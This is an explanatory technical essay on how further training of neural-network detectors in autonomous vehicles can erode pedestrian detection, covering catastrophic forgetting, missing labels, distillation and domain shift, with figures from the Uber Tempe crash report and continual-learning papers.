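# Loss and distortion of safety-critical perception in autonomous systems that keep learning

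## How autonomous systems perceive and keep learning

An autonomous system, such as a driverless car or a delivery robot, moves without a person steering it, so it has to use its own sensors to work out what is around it. Its perception component turns camera, lidar or radar data into objects, positions and classes. In current systems, this component consists mostly of trained neural networks. Developers keep training them after the first release because the systems keep encountering things on the road that the training data lacked. Further training usually makes a network better on average, but it can also make it less accurate on particular classes of object. This is dangerous when the class is safety-critical, meaning that failing to detect an object in it, such as a pedestrian or cyclist, can injure someone. From here on, "distortion" means any change through further learning that makes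 perception less accurate on a safety-critical class, whatever the cause.

### From sensor to planner

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published an unusually complete description of a driving system after the system failed in March 2018 and a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car's roof-mounted lidar measured distance with laser pulses and had a range of over 100 metres in every direction. Eight radars measured distance with radio waves, out to 180 metres in their long-range mode, and eleven cameras covered all directions around the car. Software combined the three kinds of data, tracked each object from one reading to the next, computed its heading and speed, and assigned it to one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other".

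The next stage predicted where each object would go, using the object's past positions and a typical goal for its class, so a vehicle in a traffic lane would normally be predicted to continue along it. The planner then compared these predictions with the car's own intended path and changed speed or steering if the two crossed. An object's class therefore affected whether the car slowed down, because it set the goal used to predict the object's path.

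Newer systems keep this general route but divide the work differently. Early developers built separate modules for detecting pedestrians, tracking cars and handling traffic lights, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), and the company has since moved to fewer, larger models. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a "Sensor Fusion Encoder" that turns camera, lidar and radar data into objects, their properties and embeddings (lists of numbers that later stages use but that have no human-readable labels). A slide by Tsui in *ML at Waymo* (2026) shows the same data going into a decoder that outputs driving actions and predictions about other road users. A separate layer on the car then checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law.

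Other developers have gone further towards "end-to-end" learning, in which one network turns sensor data into driving actions. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) presents a system that learns from recorded human driving, with no hand-coded driving rules. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier supporting European approval of its supervised driving system, describes a network that imitates good human drivers.

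I think two things follow for distortion.

If a system detects pedestrians with a separate module, retraining its traffic-light module cannot change how it detects them. In a shared network, every update changes weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that pedestrian detection also depends on. If a network outputs only a path, developers have no pedestrian detection score to monitor unless they add an output for it. Waymo keeps explicit objects in its design partly so that it can validate what the system does.

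### What a detector outputs, and how to score it

A detector is a network that outputs boxes or points, each with a class and a confidence. For one camera frame, the output might be forty rows, one of which gives the corners of a box, the class "pedestrian" and a confidence of 0.83. Developers choose a confidence threshold, and the system discards every row below it.

To score a detector, testers compare its boxes with reference boxes, usually drawn by people. A box commonly counts as correct if it has the right class and its overlap with the reference box is at least half of the total area the two cover. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and the miss rate is the share it misses. If it finds 80 of 100 pedestrians, its recall is 80% and its miss rate is 20%. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct. A lower threshold raises recall but usually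 lowers precision, because the detector keeps more doubtful boxes.

Average precision (AP) sums up this trade for one class over all thresholds. It is the area under the curve of precision $p$ against recall $r$, and mean average precision (mAP) is the plain average over the $C$ classes:

$$AP = \int_0^1 p(r)\,dr, \qquad mAP = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} AP_c$$

AP depends only on how the confidences rank the boxes, which is a weakness when predicting how a car will behave. Suppose further training lowers the confidences of all pedestrian boxes from around 0.8 to around 0.4 without changing their order. Pedestrian AP stays the same, but a car with its threshold at 0.5 now misses nearly all of those pedestrians.

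Because mAP is an average over classes, it can also hide a large loss in one class. A hypothetical detector has ten classes, each with an AP of 60. After an update, pedestrian AP falls by 30 points and AP for each of the other nine classes rises by 4. The change in mAP is (−30 + 9 × 4) / 10 = +0.6, so a team that relies on mAP alone would release the update as an improvement. Any gain above 3⅓ points in each of the other nine classes would outweigh the pedestrian loss, and with fifty classes, a gain of a little over 0.6 points in each of the others would be enough. The team can detect the loss only by checking pedestrian AP separately.

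### The ways a system can go on learning

"Continued learning" covers practices that differ in what the network trains on and where its weights change.

1. No change after release. The developers freeze the weights, so the system keeps its old faults and learning adds no new ones.
2. Offline retraining on fleet data. Cars record what they meet, the developers select and label the useful parts, train a new version in a data centre, test it and send it out as a software update.
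3. Sequential fine-tuning. The developers take the existing model and train it on each new batch without the old data. This saves computing and storage, and it invites forgetting.
4. On-board adaptation without labels. The vehicle updates its own weights during use. Nobody is there to label anything, so the training signal has to come from the model's own predictions or from another sensor.
5. Reinforcement learning from reward. The system drives, usually in simulation, and a score for how well it drove takes the place of labels. *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving*, a survey from December 2025, treats this as one of several kinds of "closed-loop" training, in which the system meets the consequences of its own actions. End-to-end systems make such training much harder, because the simulator has to render what the sensors would have recorded.

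Waymo's public statements describe offline retraining together with reinforcement learning. In the cycle Waymo described in August 2026, automated tools pick out driving that could be better, "auto-labelers" categorise the data, engineers retrain the models, and the result goes through simulation and then the company's safety framework. Waymo's December 2025 account adds an inner loop, in which the driving model receives rewards and penalties in a simulator. Waymo then uses large "teacher" models to train smaller "student" models that can run on the car. The company says it deploys an improved version only after its safety framework has confirmed the absence of unreasonable risk. It does not say whether the reward changes the weights of the perception encoder, though the design allows training signals to pass through the whole model.

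Tesla's statements point to offline training as well. The company trains its network on driving clips and promises on its product page, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, that the car "will continuously improve with future software updates". According to the news site Teslarati, Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said in a talk that the fleet's data amounts to the equivalent of 500 years of driving a day, and that software selects the most valuable samples for training.

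An older, undated post by Motional, another robotaxi developer, is more specific about pedestrians. Motional's engineers search the fleet's logs for pedestrians the perception system had trouble detecting, such as someone half hidden between parked cars. Human annotators label the bad detections, and the engineers add them to the training data and retrain the model. The new model can go back to the cars if it has improved on both a dedicated pedestrian dataset and the overall dataset. A rule like this would have stopped the invented update described above.

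The public statements of Waymo, Tesla and Motional contain no evidence of a fielded vehicle that changes its perception weights on board. The closest statement is Elon Musk's remark, which Electrek reported in June 2026, that coming Tesla releases "will remember your parking preferences", but a stored list of places would be enough for that. This is weak evidence that no such vehicle exists, because three companies are not the whole industry and a developer could adapt weights on the car without announcing it. Still, a car that changed its own perception weights between two trips would bypass the release checks that Waymo and Motional describe.

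"Retrain" can mean training on all the data, old and new, or continuing to train the last version on mostly new data. The choice makes a large difference to how much a network forgets. Motional writes of expanding its training data, which suggests that it keeps the old examples. It is unclear from Waymo's posts which method the company uses.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp loss of earlier ability when a network trains on new data. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989 as catastrophic interference. They trained a network on the 17 single-digit additions that involve a one until it answered them all correctly, and then on the 17 that involve a two. After one round of training on the twos, the network could no longer answer the ones correctly. It also did worse at first on 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets. When they trained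 a network on two lists of word pairs together, it learned both without trouble, so the forgetting came from the order of training, not a lack of capacity. Roger Ratcliff found the same pattern in 1990 with models of recognition memory, and adding units did not prevent it.

The mechanism is simple enough to write down. Training moves the weights a small step $\eta$ against the gradient $g_{new}$, the direction in which the error on the new data rises fastest. To a first approximation, the error on the old data then changes by

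$$\Delta L_{old} \approx -\eta\,\langle g_{new},\, g_{old}\rangle$$

If the two gradients point roughly the same way, their inner product is positive and performance on the old task improves along with the new one. If they point in opposing directions, performance on the old task gets worse, and the training procedure cannot detect the decline without old data in the training set.

Researchers call the resulting tension the stability–plasticity dilemma: weights that move freely take in new knowledge and lose the old, while weights that hardly move keep the old and learn little. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, proposed a measure for the loss. Let $R_{i,j}$ be the test accuracy on task $j$ after the network has finished training on task $i$, with $T$ tasks in all. Backward transfer is

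$$BWT = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}\right)$$

that is, the score on each earlier task at the end of training minus the score just after the network had learned it, averaged over those tasks. A large negative value means catastrophic forgetting. A positive value means that later training helped.

One of their experiments used twenty tasks, each with handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. A single network trained on the tasks in order, with five passes over each, ended with an average accuracy of 43% and a backward transfer of −0.40. The same kind of network reached 89% when trained on the examples in shuffled order. More training on each task made the forgetting worse, since one pass gave a backward transfer of only −0.08. Using a separate small network for each task prevented forgetting but reached just 67%. Their own method, which keeps a few old examples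 and corrects any training step that would raise the error on them, reached 89% with a backward transfer of −0.02.

These results are for digits rather than street scenes, so the effect sizes do not carry over to a car. The same measure can be used for a car, with AP in place of accuracy. But because it is an average, a gain on four old tasks can hide a loss on a fifth, just as mAP can hide a loss on one class.

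### Why pedestrians are exposed

Pedestrians are rare in many streams of driving data. At the site of the Tempe crash, the NTSB recorded an average of 16,800 northbound vehicles a day, and a one-day count found 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists, or about 250 vehicles for each pedestrian. The investigators thought the usual number of pedestrians was lower, because a nearby business had a musical event that day. This road is an extreme case because it has no sidewalks, and the ratio would be quite different in a city centre. But a network learning from data from a road like this could lose much of its ability to recognise pedestrians while its total training error barely changed.

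Pedestrians are also small in the image. With a camera whose focal length is 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide covers about 34 by 10 pixels at a distance of 50 metres. The back of a car covers roughly three times that area. Pedestrians also vary in appearance because they crouch, carry things, push bicycles and disappear behind parked cars. Motional's engineers mention pedestrians in feather costumes on the Las Vegas Strip.

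The last reason, perhaps the most awkward for a system that learns from its own records, is that most missed pedestrians come to no harm, because they stay on the pavement or the car was not going to hit them. The drive looks normal, the log has no bounding box where the person stood, and a tool that searches for bad driving has nothing to flag. If a model of similar ability labels the recording, it may well miss the same person, and the next round of training then treats the spot as empty street. Developers can recover some of these cases with a slower offline system that uses later frames, in which the person is closer and easier to detect. This doesn't work if the person never became clear in any frame. Motional uses an offline perception system to produce some of its training data.

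### Two faults that resemble distortion

Even when later training has damaged nothing, a car can fail to recognise a pedestrian because its system never had the concept it needed. The Tempe crash is the standard example. A woman was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the system tracked her until the impact, but it classified her in turn as a vehicle, as "other" and as a bicycle, and never as a pedestrian. Each time the class changed, the system discarded her earlier positions and restarted its prediction, often assuming she was standing still.

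Classifying the pedestrian correctly would have helped only in part. The NTSB found that the system was not designed to assign pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. It could have predicted her crossing from her movement, but only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian. The system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but its design delayed braking for one second. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and that Uber's weak safety management contributed.

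Uber's system had no concept of a pedestrian crossing midblock, although its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and their operators reported occasionally meeting people who did so. After the crash, Uber changed the system so that it treated crossing anywhere as a possible goal for pedestrians and kept an object's history when its class changed. More training data alone would not have produced these design changes.

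The other fault is a change in the input to an unchanged model. Dirt on a lens, a misaligned camera, or a first winter of snow can lower the model's recall. In Tempe, the system reported no sensor failure during the trip, and Uber had recalibrated the sensors five days earlier.

Engineers can often distinguish the three faults by testing versions of the model on recordings. If an earlier version detects the pedestrian in a recording and the current version misses her, further learning caused the fault. If no version ever detected such a person, the model probably never had the ability. If the current version still does well on old recordings but badly on new ones, the input has changed. In practice the faults overlap, because the usual remedy for a missing concept or a changed input is to retrain the model on new data, which can itself cause distortion.

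## Detectors that learn new object classes and lose old ones

Suppose a city fills with rental e-scooters and a robotaxi developer wants its cars to detect them. The cheapest way is to collect images of e-scooters, pay people to draw boxes around only the e-scooters, and train the existing detector further on those images. Researchers call this class-incremental learning. In their usual test, the developers no longer have the old training data and label only the new class in the new images. Researchers then measure how well the updated detector still finds the old classes.

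### "Person" after one update

Shmelkov, Schmid and Alahari (2017) ran this test in *Incremental Learning of Object Detectors without Catastrophic Forgetting*, using PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of about 10,000 everyday photographs with 20 labelled classes. Their detector, a variant of Fast R-CNN, received each image with about 2,000 candidate boxes, scored every box for each class and for "background", and corrected the box's edges. They first trained it on 19 classes, including "person". Then they added an output for the twentieth, "tvmonitor", and trained for another 3,000 to 5,000 steps on the few hundred images that contained a television or monitor, ignoring every other label in those images.

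Plain fine-tuning reduced AP for "person" from 70.2 to 9.1. The mean over the 19 old classes fell from 68.4 to 25.0, while the new class, "tvmonitor", reached 52.1. With the paper's proposed method, "person" ended at 70.4, the old classes averaged 68.3, and "tvmonitor" reached 58.3. A detector trained on all 20 classes at once scored 76.3 on "person" and 73.9 on "tvmonitor".

With a score of 9.1, the updated detector probably missed more than 90% of the people in the test images. The 2007 benchmark computes AP by averaging precision at eleven levels of recall, from 0 to 100%, and 9.1% is one eleventh. A detector gets this score if its most confident boxes are right but it finds fewer than one object in ten.

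The exact numbers are a poor guide to how a current car would perform, because the result is from 2017, the design was already being replaced, and the people in VOC are mostly posing or sitting, not crossing a road. The pattern across classes is more useful. Six old classes ended with a score of exactly 9.1: bottle, chair, dining table, person, potted plant and sofa. Cow, horse and sheep kept scores between 44 and 52. The first six are likely to appear in a living room with a television, and the animals are not. One cause seems to have lowered the scores of all the old classes, and another to have lowered those of the classes that appeared without labels in the new images.

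### Interference in shared weights

The general cause, as in all catastrophic forgetting, is that old and new classes share weights. A training step on new data therefore increases the training error on pedestrians when the gradients for the new data and for pedestrians point in opposing directions.

Take a network with only two weights and a learning rate of 0.1. On the new images the gradient is (1, −2), and on pedestrians it is (1, 1). The step moves the weights by (−0.1, +0.2). This lowers the loss on the new images by about 0.5. For pedestrians, the change in the first weight lowers the loss by 0.1 and the change in the second raises it by 0.2:

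$$\Delta L_{ped} \approx -0.1 \times \big(1 \times 1 + (-2) \times 1\big) = +0.1$$

If the developers had included pedestrian images in the same step, training would have used the sum of the gradients, (2, −1). The weights would have moved by (−0.2, +0.1), lowering the loss on the new images by 0.4 and the pedestrian loss by 0.1.

In a real network, the first steps on new data tend to do little harm, because training normally stops near a point where the gradient of the pedestrian loss is close to zero. As the weights move away from that point, the gradient grows and each further step can do more harm. Shmelkov and colleagues found that without protection, the scores of the old classes degraded quickly, after a few hundred steps.

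Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Model Forgetting Cycle in Long-Incremental 3D Object Detection*, derived a limit on the total damage over many updates. If the detector finished learning some old classes by stage $s$, with training data distributed as $P_i$, then by stage $t$ the loss on those classes has risen by at most

$$\sum_{u=s+1}^{t}\left(\eta_u K\, W_1(P_i,P_u)\,\lVert g_u\rVert + \frac{L\,\eta_u^2}{2}\lVert g_u\rVert^2\right)$$

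Here $\eta_u$ is the learning rate at stage $u$, $g_u$ is the gradient on that stage's data, and $W_1$ is a distance between the old and new data distributions. The constants $K$ and $L$ describe how sharply the loss responds to changes in the data and in the weights. The formula gives only a worst case, and $K$ and $L$ are hard to estimate for a large detector. According to the formula, forgetting can be severe when the new data differ strongly from the old, when the gradients are large, and when there are many updates.

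*Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Learning* (Aleixo et al., 2023) lists four causes of forgetting that an earlier survey had identified for classifiers: drift in the weights, drift in the final layer's outputs, confusion between similar examples from different tasks, and a bias towards the latest task. The list does not include the living-room pattern, which arises in detection because an image usually holds several objects and somebody has to label each of them.

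### Missing labels

New street images labelled only for e-scooters still contain pedestrians. A standard detector treats any region without a label as background, so each unlabelled pedestrian becomes a training example of something to ignore.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate for a detector with a sigmoid output, which turns a raw score $z$ into a confidence $p$ between 0 and 1. With the usual cross-entropy loss and a label $y$ of 1 for a pedestrian and 0 for background, the gradient on the raw score is

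$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = p - y$$

If the detector recognises a pedestrian with confidence 0.9 and the pedestrian is labelled, the gradient is −0.1, and training raises the score slightly. If the label is missing, the gradient is +0.9, and training lowers the score nine times as strongly. The more confidently the detector recognises an unlabelled pedestrian, the more strongly training lowers the score. Many detectors use a loss that gives less weight to easy background regions, which does not help here because a region the detector confidently classifies as a pedestrian counts as a hard one.

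The same formula covers the case where only some pedestrians lack labels. Let $q$ be the share that have one, and assume the detector cannot tell labelled from unlabelled pedestrians. The average gradient is then

$$q(p-1) + (1-q)p = p - q$$

which is zero when $p = q$. Confidence drifts towards the share of labelled pedestrians. At 30% labelled it settles near 0.3, and a car with a threshold of 0.5 misses them all.

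I find this partial case more worrying for the industry than the strict one. Labelling every class in every new image avoids the problem, and no serious developer would deliberately leave all pedestrians unlabelled. But a team may merge datasets that have different lists of classes, or rely on an automatic labelling tool that overlooks some people. In *Continual Learning Strategy in One-Stage Object Detection Framework Based on Experience Replay*, Shieh, ul Haq and colleagues (2020) give a realistic reason for merging: scooters are common in Taiwan, but well-known driving datasets such as KITTI have no class for them.

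Cermelli, Mancini and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling the Background for Incremental Learning in Semantic Segmentation*, named the problem "background shift". In segmentation, a network assigns a class to every pixel. The "background" class includes whatever the current labels leave out, so its meaning changes from one update to the next. In one of their illustrations, "person" is the old class that later labels count as background.

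Their remedy changes the loss. In a region without a label, the network no longer has to predict background. It may predict background or any old class, and the loss depends on the sum of those probabilities:

$$L = -\log\Big(p_{background} + \sum_{o\,\in\,old} p_o\Big)$$

Suppose the network gives an unlabelled pedestrian a probability of 0.90 for "person", 0.05 for background and 0.05 for the new class. The standard loss is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. The corrected loss is −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, so training with it does little to make the network unlearn the pedestrian.

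Cermelli, Geraci and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Missing Annotations for Incremental Learning in Object Detection*, applied this to detectors and measured how much it contributed. They trained a detector on 15 VOC classes, including "person", and then added five more. Plain fine-tuning left the old classes with a mean AP of 14.2. The corrected loss alone raised this to 40.0, and adding distillation, explained below, raised it to 73.0, compared with 76.8 for training on all 20 classes together. At least 25.8 of the lost points therefore came from missing labels. The remaining gain cannot all be credited to less interference, because distillation also counteracts the effect of missing labels.

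In one run of the 2017 experiment, Shmelkov and colleagues froze the convolutional layers so that the shared image features could not change. AP for "horse" was almost unchanged at 80.0, but AP for "person" still fell by about half, to 35.9, and AP for "chair" fell to 9.1. Because the features were fixed, the wrong background labels are the most likely explanation for such an uneven loss.

Pedestrians are like the chair rather than the horse, because almost any new class a car needs to learn will appear on streets where there are also people.

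Keeping some old images does not solve this alone. *Knowing the Unknown* (2026) points out that unlabelled objects in the new images are still treated as background. Shieh and colleagues therefore combined stored images with a rule that drops a box from part of the loss whenever the detector assigns it to an old class. They tested this on Taiwanese highway images, starting with four-wheeled vehicles and then adding riders, two-wheelers and people. AP for four-wheeled vehicles fell from 91.3 to 85.2, while AP for "person" reached 65.6, close to the 66.9 from training on all four classes together. But the test images contained only 202 people, and "person" was one of the new classes, so the experiment shows that the detector could learn to detect people late, but not whether it would still detect them after learning more classes.

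### Distillation from the earlier version

Distillation means training one model to reproduce the outputs of another. In class-incremental learning, the other model is an earlier version of the detector. Shmelkov and colleagues use distillation in this way.

1. The developers make two copies of the trained detector. They freeze one copy. To the other they add outputs for the new class, and only this second copy goes on learning.
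2. Both copies process each new image. From the 2,000 or so candidate boxes, the method takes the 128 that the frozen copy considers least likely to be background and picks 64 of them at random.
3. For these 64 boxes it compares the raw scores for the old classes, taken before the network turns them into probabilities, and the corrections to the box edges.
4. It adds the squared differences to the ordinary loss for the new class and updates the learning copy.
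5. When the next new class arrives, the updated detector becomes the frozen copy.

With $y$ for the raw scores after subtracting their mean, $t$ for the box corrections, $A$ for the frozen copy, $B$ for the learning copy and $|C_A|$ for the number of old classes, the added term is

$$L_{dist} = \frac{1}{64\,|C_A|}\sum\left[(y_A - y_B)^2 + (t_A - t_B)^2\right]$$

The term counters interference by supplying a gradient for the old classes without any old images. It is zero at the start, when the copies' outputs match, and grows as soon as an update changes the detector's output for "person". In the two-weight example above, it would stand in for the missing (1, 1).

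The frozen copy counters missing labels because it still recognises an unlabelled pedestrian in a new image and gives the learning copy a target there. The wrong background label remains in the loss, but this target partly offsets its effect. For a single sigmoid output that starts at 0.9, adding the squared difference between the two copies' raw scores to the loss with a weight of 1 makes the confidence settle at about 0.85. Without that term, it would keep falling towards zero.

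The choice of boxes strongly affected how well the detector found people. When the experimenters added five classes one after another and drew the 64 boxes from all 2,000 candidates, most of the boxes showed empty background, and "person" ended at 9.1, compared with 69.6 under the normal selection. The detector also forgot more when the term's weight was a tenth of the chosen value, while ten times that value made training unstable and hindered learning of the new classes.

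Distillation can also hinder learning the new class. The frozen copy never learned e-scooters, so it scores them as background, and a learning copy that imitates it closely will do the same. Cermelli and colleagues address this by comparing the frozen copy's background probability with the learning copy's combined probability for background and the new classes.

The good result from 2017 does not always carry over to other detectors. When Shieh and colleagues adapted the method to YOLO, a faster design, and repeated the television test, "person" scored 38.5, against 83.1 with full training. They were comparing the 2017 method with their own, so they may not have tuned it as carefully. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that distilling from the preceding version is competitive for detection in a language-and-image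 model with seven billion parameters.

### What current detectors reach

Larger and newer detectors forget just as thoroughly under plain fine-tuning. The remedies have improved, particularly for long sequences of updates.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a transformer-based detector in *Focus, Align, and Sustain* using COCO, a set of everyday photographs with 80 classes. They trained it on 70 classes and then added the other ten. With plain fine-tuning, the score on the old classes fell from 48.0 to 0.0. With labels produced by the earlier version of the detector, it was 32.4. The full method, which adds distillation and a store of old images equal to 10% of the training set, scored 46.9. Over all 80 classes, the full method scored 45.5, compared with 47.0 for joint training and 42.4 for the best 2025 method in the comparison. When they started from 40 classes and added the other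 40 in four batches, the full method's final score was 42.9, and a 2019 method's was 8.4.

*CL3DOD* (Khan, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to driving, using lidar data. On KITTI, the detector first learned cars, pedestrians and cyclists, then vans and trucks. The method fills in missing labels with confident detections from the earlier version of the detector, uses distillation, and compares the detector with a slowly moving average of itself.

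| Source | Old classes, then new | Before the update | After plain fine-tuning | After the proposed method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shmelkov and colleagues | 19 VOC classes, then 1 | 68.4 | 25.0 | 68.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 70 COCO classes, then 10 | 48.0 | 0.0 | 46.9 |
| Khan and colleagues | 3 KITTI classes, then 2 | 79.0 | 0.1 | 66.2 |

Each score is a mean over the old classes. Scores are comparable within a row but not between rows, because the benchmarks have different rules for when a box is correct, and the KITTI figures are for its "easy" objects.

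After fine-tuning, the unrounded mean AP on KITTI across cars, pedestrians and cyclists was 0.06, so pedestrian AP was at most 0.18. With the proposed method, the mean was 12.8 points lower than before the update. This is a total loss of 38.5 points across the three classes, but the mean does not show how much of it fell on pedestrians. Joint training on all five classes scored 76.5 on the old three, so most of the loss came from learning the classes in sequence.

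On nuScenes, a larger driving dataset, the same researchers trained the detector in three stages, introducing pedestrians in the second along with buses and trucks. After the third stage, the score for that group was 0.00 with plain fine-tuning. With their method it was 66.7, about two points lower than when the detector had just learned the group. This is much better than their KITTI result, though it is again an average for the group.

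Freezing a detector's old parts protects the old classes but gives up most of the benefit of the update. On KITTI, a frozen version kept 80.3 on the old classes but reached only 12.0 on vans and trucks, compared with 27.1 for joint training. The 2017 experiment showed the same trade-off. With all the old layers frozen, "person" stayed at 69.8 and "tvmonitor" reached only 41.6.

Small objects need to be checked separately, because a distant pedestrian covers few pixels. *C2Path* (2026) reports an AP of 29.8 for small COCO objects and 60.6 for large ones after incremental training. Detectors generally do worse on small objects, so the gap is not itself a sign of forgetting, but an average over all sizes overstates how well the detector performs on distant pedestrians.

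All these tests add classes. Many updates to a car's detector keep the same classes but add data from new weather or new places. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Thermal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026) treats this as a separate setting, and the forgetting rates in these tests may not apply to it.

### Misses that distillation preserves

Distillation preserves the old detector's behaviour, including its mistakes. If the old detector scores a crouching person as background, the new one is trained to do the same. Filling in missing labels with the old detector's predictions has the same effect, because a person it detects with too little confidence gets no label. In both cases, the ordinary loss also counts that person as background, because nobody labelled pedestrians in the new images. A detector with 80% recall is in effect trained to keep missing the other 20%, though it may still detect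 a few of them by chance.

Losses from one update can become permanent in the same way. When Shmelkov and colleagues added five classes one at a time, the score for "person" fell from 76.2 to 70.0 with the first addition, despite distillation. The weakened detector then served as the frozen copy for adding the next class. After the remaining four additions the score was 69.6, so distillation had held it steady at the lower level.

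The errors can also accumulate. If each update keeps 95% of the pedestrians that the previous version detected and recovers none of the rest, recall falls from 80% to about 62% after five updates. Qian and colleagues observed this kind of decline on indoor scenes with 40 classes. The labels that each version produced for the next got worse at each stage, and the detectors trained on them got worse in turn. *Class-Incremental Motion Forecasting* (2026) adds nuScenes classes one by one, from most to least frequent. Pedestrians come second, after cars, so a detector trained in this order would have to retain them through five more updates.

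To break the cycle, Qian and colleagues keep a small set of old scenes with human-checked labels. They measure recall for each class on these scenes several times during an update, then train more often on the scenes where the detector has begun to miss objects. The detector can then learn to find pedestrians that its earlier version missed, because the labels come from people rather than from that version. This works only for the kinds of pedestrian labelled in the set.

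## Detectors trained on new weather, light and places

When a robotaxi company expands from a sunny city to a snowy one, its cars meet the same kinds of object under different conditions. Researchers call it domain-incremental learning when a network trains on successive batches of data with the same classes but different conditions. The developers can label every pedestrian, car and cyclist in the new images, which avoids training the network to treat unlabelled pedestrians as background. But training on snow changes the same weights the network uses in sunshine, so it can undo part of what the network learned there.

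### Fine-tuning on one condition after another

Witte, Schuster and colleagues (2023), in *Severity of Catastrophic Forgetting in Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, measured forgetting on two datasets. BDD100K holds 100,000 labelled images from the United States, each marked with its weather, time of day and road type. SODA10M holds 10 million unlabelled and 20,000 labelled images from Chinese cities, with similar marks. The researchers tested whether forgetting depends on the order of the conditions, the distribution of the data and the detector's design, and whether new classes cause worse forgetting than new conditions. In each run they trained a detector on one condition and then fine-tuned it on the next, without reusing old images or protecting the old weights.

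They compared four detectors on SODA10M. Two were versions of Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions that may hold an object and then classifies them. One version extracted image features with ResNet, a convolutional network, and the other with Swin, a transformer. The other two detectors were FCOS, which predicts boxes directly, without proposals, and Deformable DETR, which uses a transformer to produce its boxes. The table gives relative backward transfer, the change in mAP on earlier conditions as a percentage of mAP.

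| Detector | Day, then night | City, highway, country road | Clear, overcast, rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN with ResNet | −19.6% | −10.9% | −15.2% |
| Faster R-CNN with Swin | −14.8% | −9.8% | −8.5% |
| FCOS | −27.1% | −20.2% | −20.9% |
| Deformable DETR | −25.4% | −20.9% | −27.0% |

Every detector forgot in every sequence, but much less than detectors forget when they learn new classes. Training on night images lowered the first detector's daytime mAP by either about 16% or 19.6%, depending on how the paper calculated its reported change of −19.6%. The paper's formula divides by the score at the end of training, which would make the loss about 16% of the original score. But that formula cannot produce a gain above 100%, and the paper reports a gain of 176% in another experiment. If the researchers divided by the starting score instead, the loss was the full 19.6%.

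This barely shows in an average over conditions. After the night training, the same detector's mean mAP over day and night was 0.434, only 0.012 below the 0.446 it reached when trained on all the data at once.

The order of the conditions strongly affected results on BDD100K with Faster R-CNN and ResNet. Training on day, then night, then dawn or dusk, from the most common condition to the rarest, gave a relative backward transfer of −15.0%, while the reverse order gave +11.5%. For road types, training from common to rare gave −18.3% and a final mean mAP of 0.244. The reverse order gave the 176% gain and a final mean mAP of 0.286, compared with 0.304 for joint training.

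The positive figures are partly an artefact of starting with very little data. Only 0.03% of the BDD100K images, about 30, show gas stations. A detector trained first on these images learns almost nothing, so training on tens of thousands of later street images improves its score on gas stations too. This late learning counts as positive backward transfer, the opposite of forgetting.

Developers usually train the first release on plentiful data from ordinary driving, then add fog, snow and other conditions for which they have fewer images. This is the less favourable order, because each update that uses only the new images fits the detector more closely to a small and unusual sample.

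### New classes, and the missing pedestrian scores

Forgetting was far worse when Witte and colleagues added classes. They trained Faster R-CNN on nine BDD100K classes and then on pedestrians alone, without labels for the first nine. AP fell to 0.00 for all nine original classes, including cars, which had started at 0.497.

Witte and colleagues then tested whether missing labels caused the forgetting. They used the hidden reference boxes to find the old objects in the new images and dropped the losses that penalized the detector for finding them. They report, without figures, that the detector forgot the old classes just as badly. This seems to contradict Cermelli and colleagues, whose corrected loss recovered part of the lost AP. But Cermelli's loss trains the network to assign regions with unlabelled old objects to "background or an old class" over the new class, while dropping the loss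 only removes a wrong signal. Interference between old and new classes may be enough on its own to bring the scores to zero.

Pedestrians were always among the classes learned last in these experiments, so their scores (0.333 in the run with nine earlier classes) measure how well the detector learned them, not how well it retained them after further training. For weather, light and type of road, the paper gives only the mean over all classes, which could hide a large loss for pedestrians.

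Khan and colleagues also did not test new weather or new cities in their 2026 lidar experiments on KITTI and nuScenes. The same recorded scenes could appear at every stage, and only the set of labelled classes changed. The scores are averages over groups of classes, so they do not show the result for pedestrians.

### Pedestrian miss rates between two datasets

The clearest evidence comes from detectors that detect only people. *Continual Learning for Out-of-Distribution Pedestrian Detection* (2023) trained Faster R-CNN on one dataset for ten epochs (full passes through the data), fine-tuned it on another for ten, and tested it on both. The datasets were CityPersons, with about 5,000 street images taken from a car, and CrowdHuman, with about 15,000 images of crowds.

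The table shows the log-average miss rate on the dataset that the detector learned first. To calculate it, testers vary the confidence threshold to allow different numbers of false alarms per image, measure the share of pedestrians missed at each setting, and average the results on a logarithmic scale. A lower rate is better.

| First dataset, and how much of the person is hidden | Before fine-tuning | After plain fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with weight protection |
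|---|---|---|---|
| CityPersons, nothing | 15.0 | 27.0 | 23.6 |
| CityPersons, up to 35% | 23.4 | 36.0 | 31.4 |
| CityPersons, 35–80% | 67.4 | 78.7 | 74.4 |
| CrowdHuman, nothing | 40.8 | 50.6 | 45.3 |
| CrowdHuman, up to 35% | 55.5 | 63.2 | 58.5 |
| CrowdHuman, 35–80% | 73.1 | 85.3 | 81.2 |

The top row shows the most troubling result for autonomous driving. The detector had learned to find fully visible people in street images, but after training on three times as many images of people, its miss rate on fully visible people rose by 80%. A team could easily make this mistake, since adding pedestrian data seems like a way to improve pedestrian detection.

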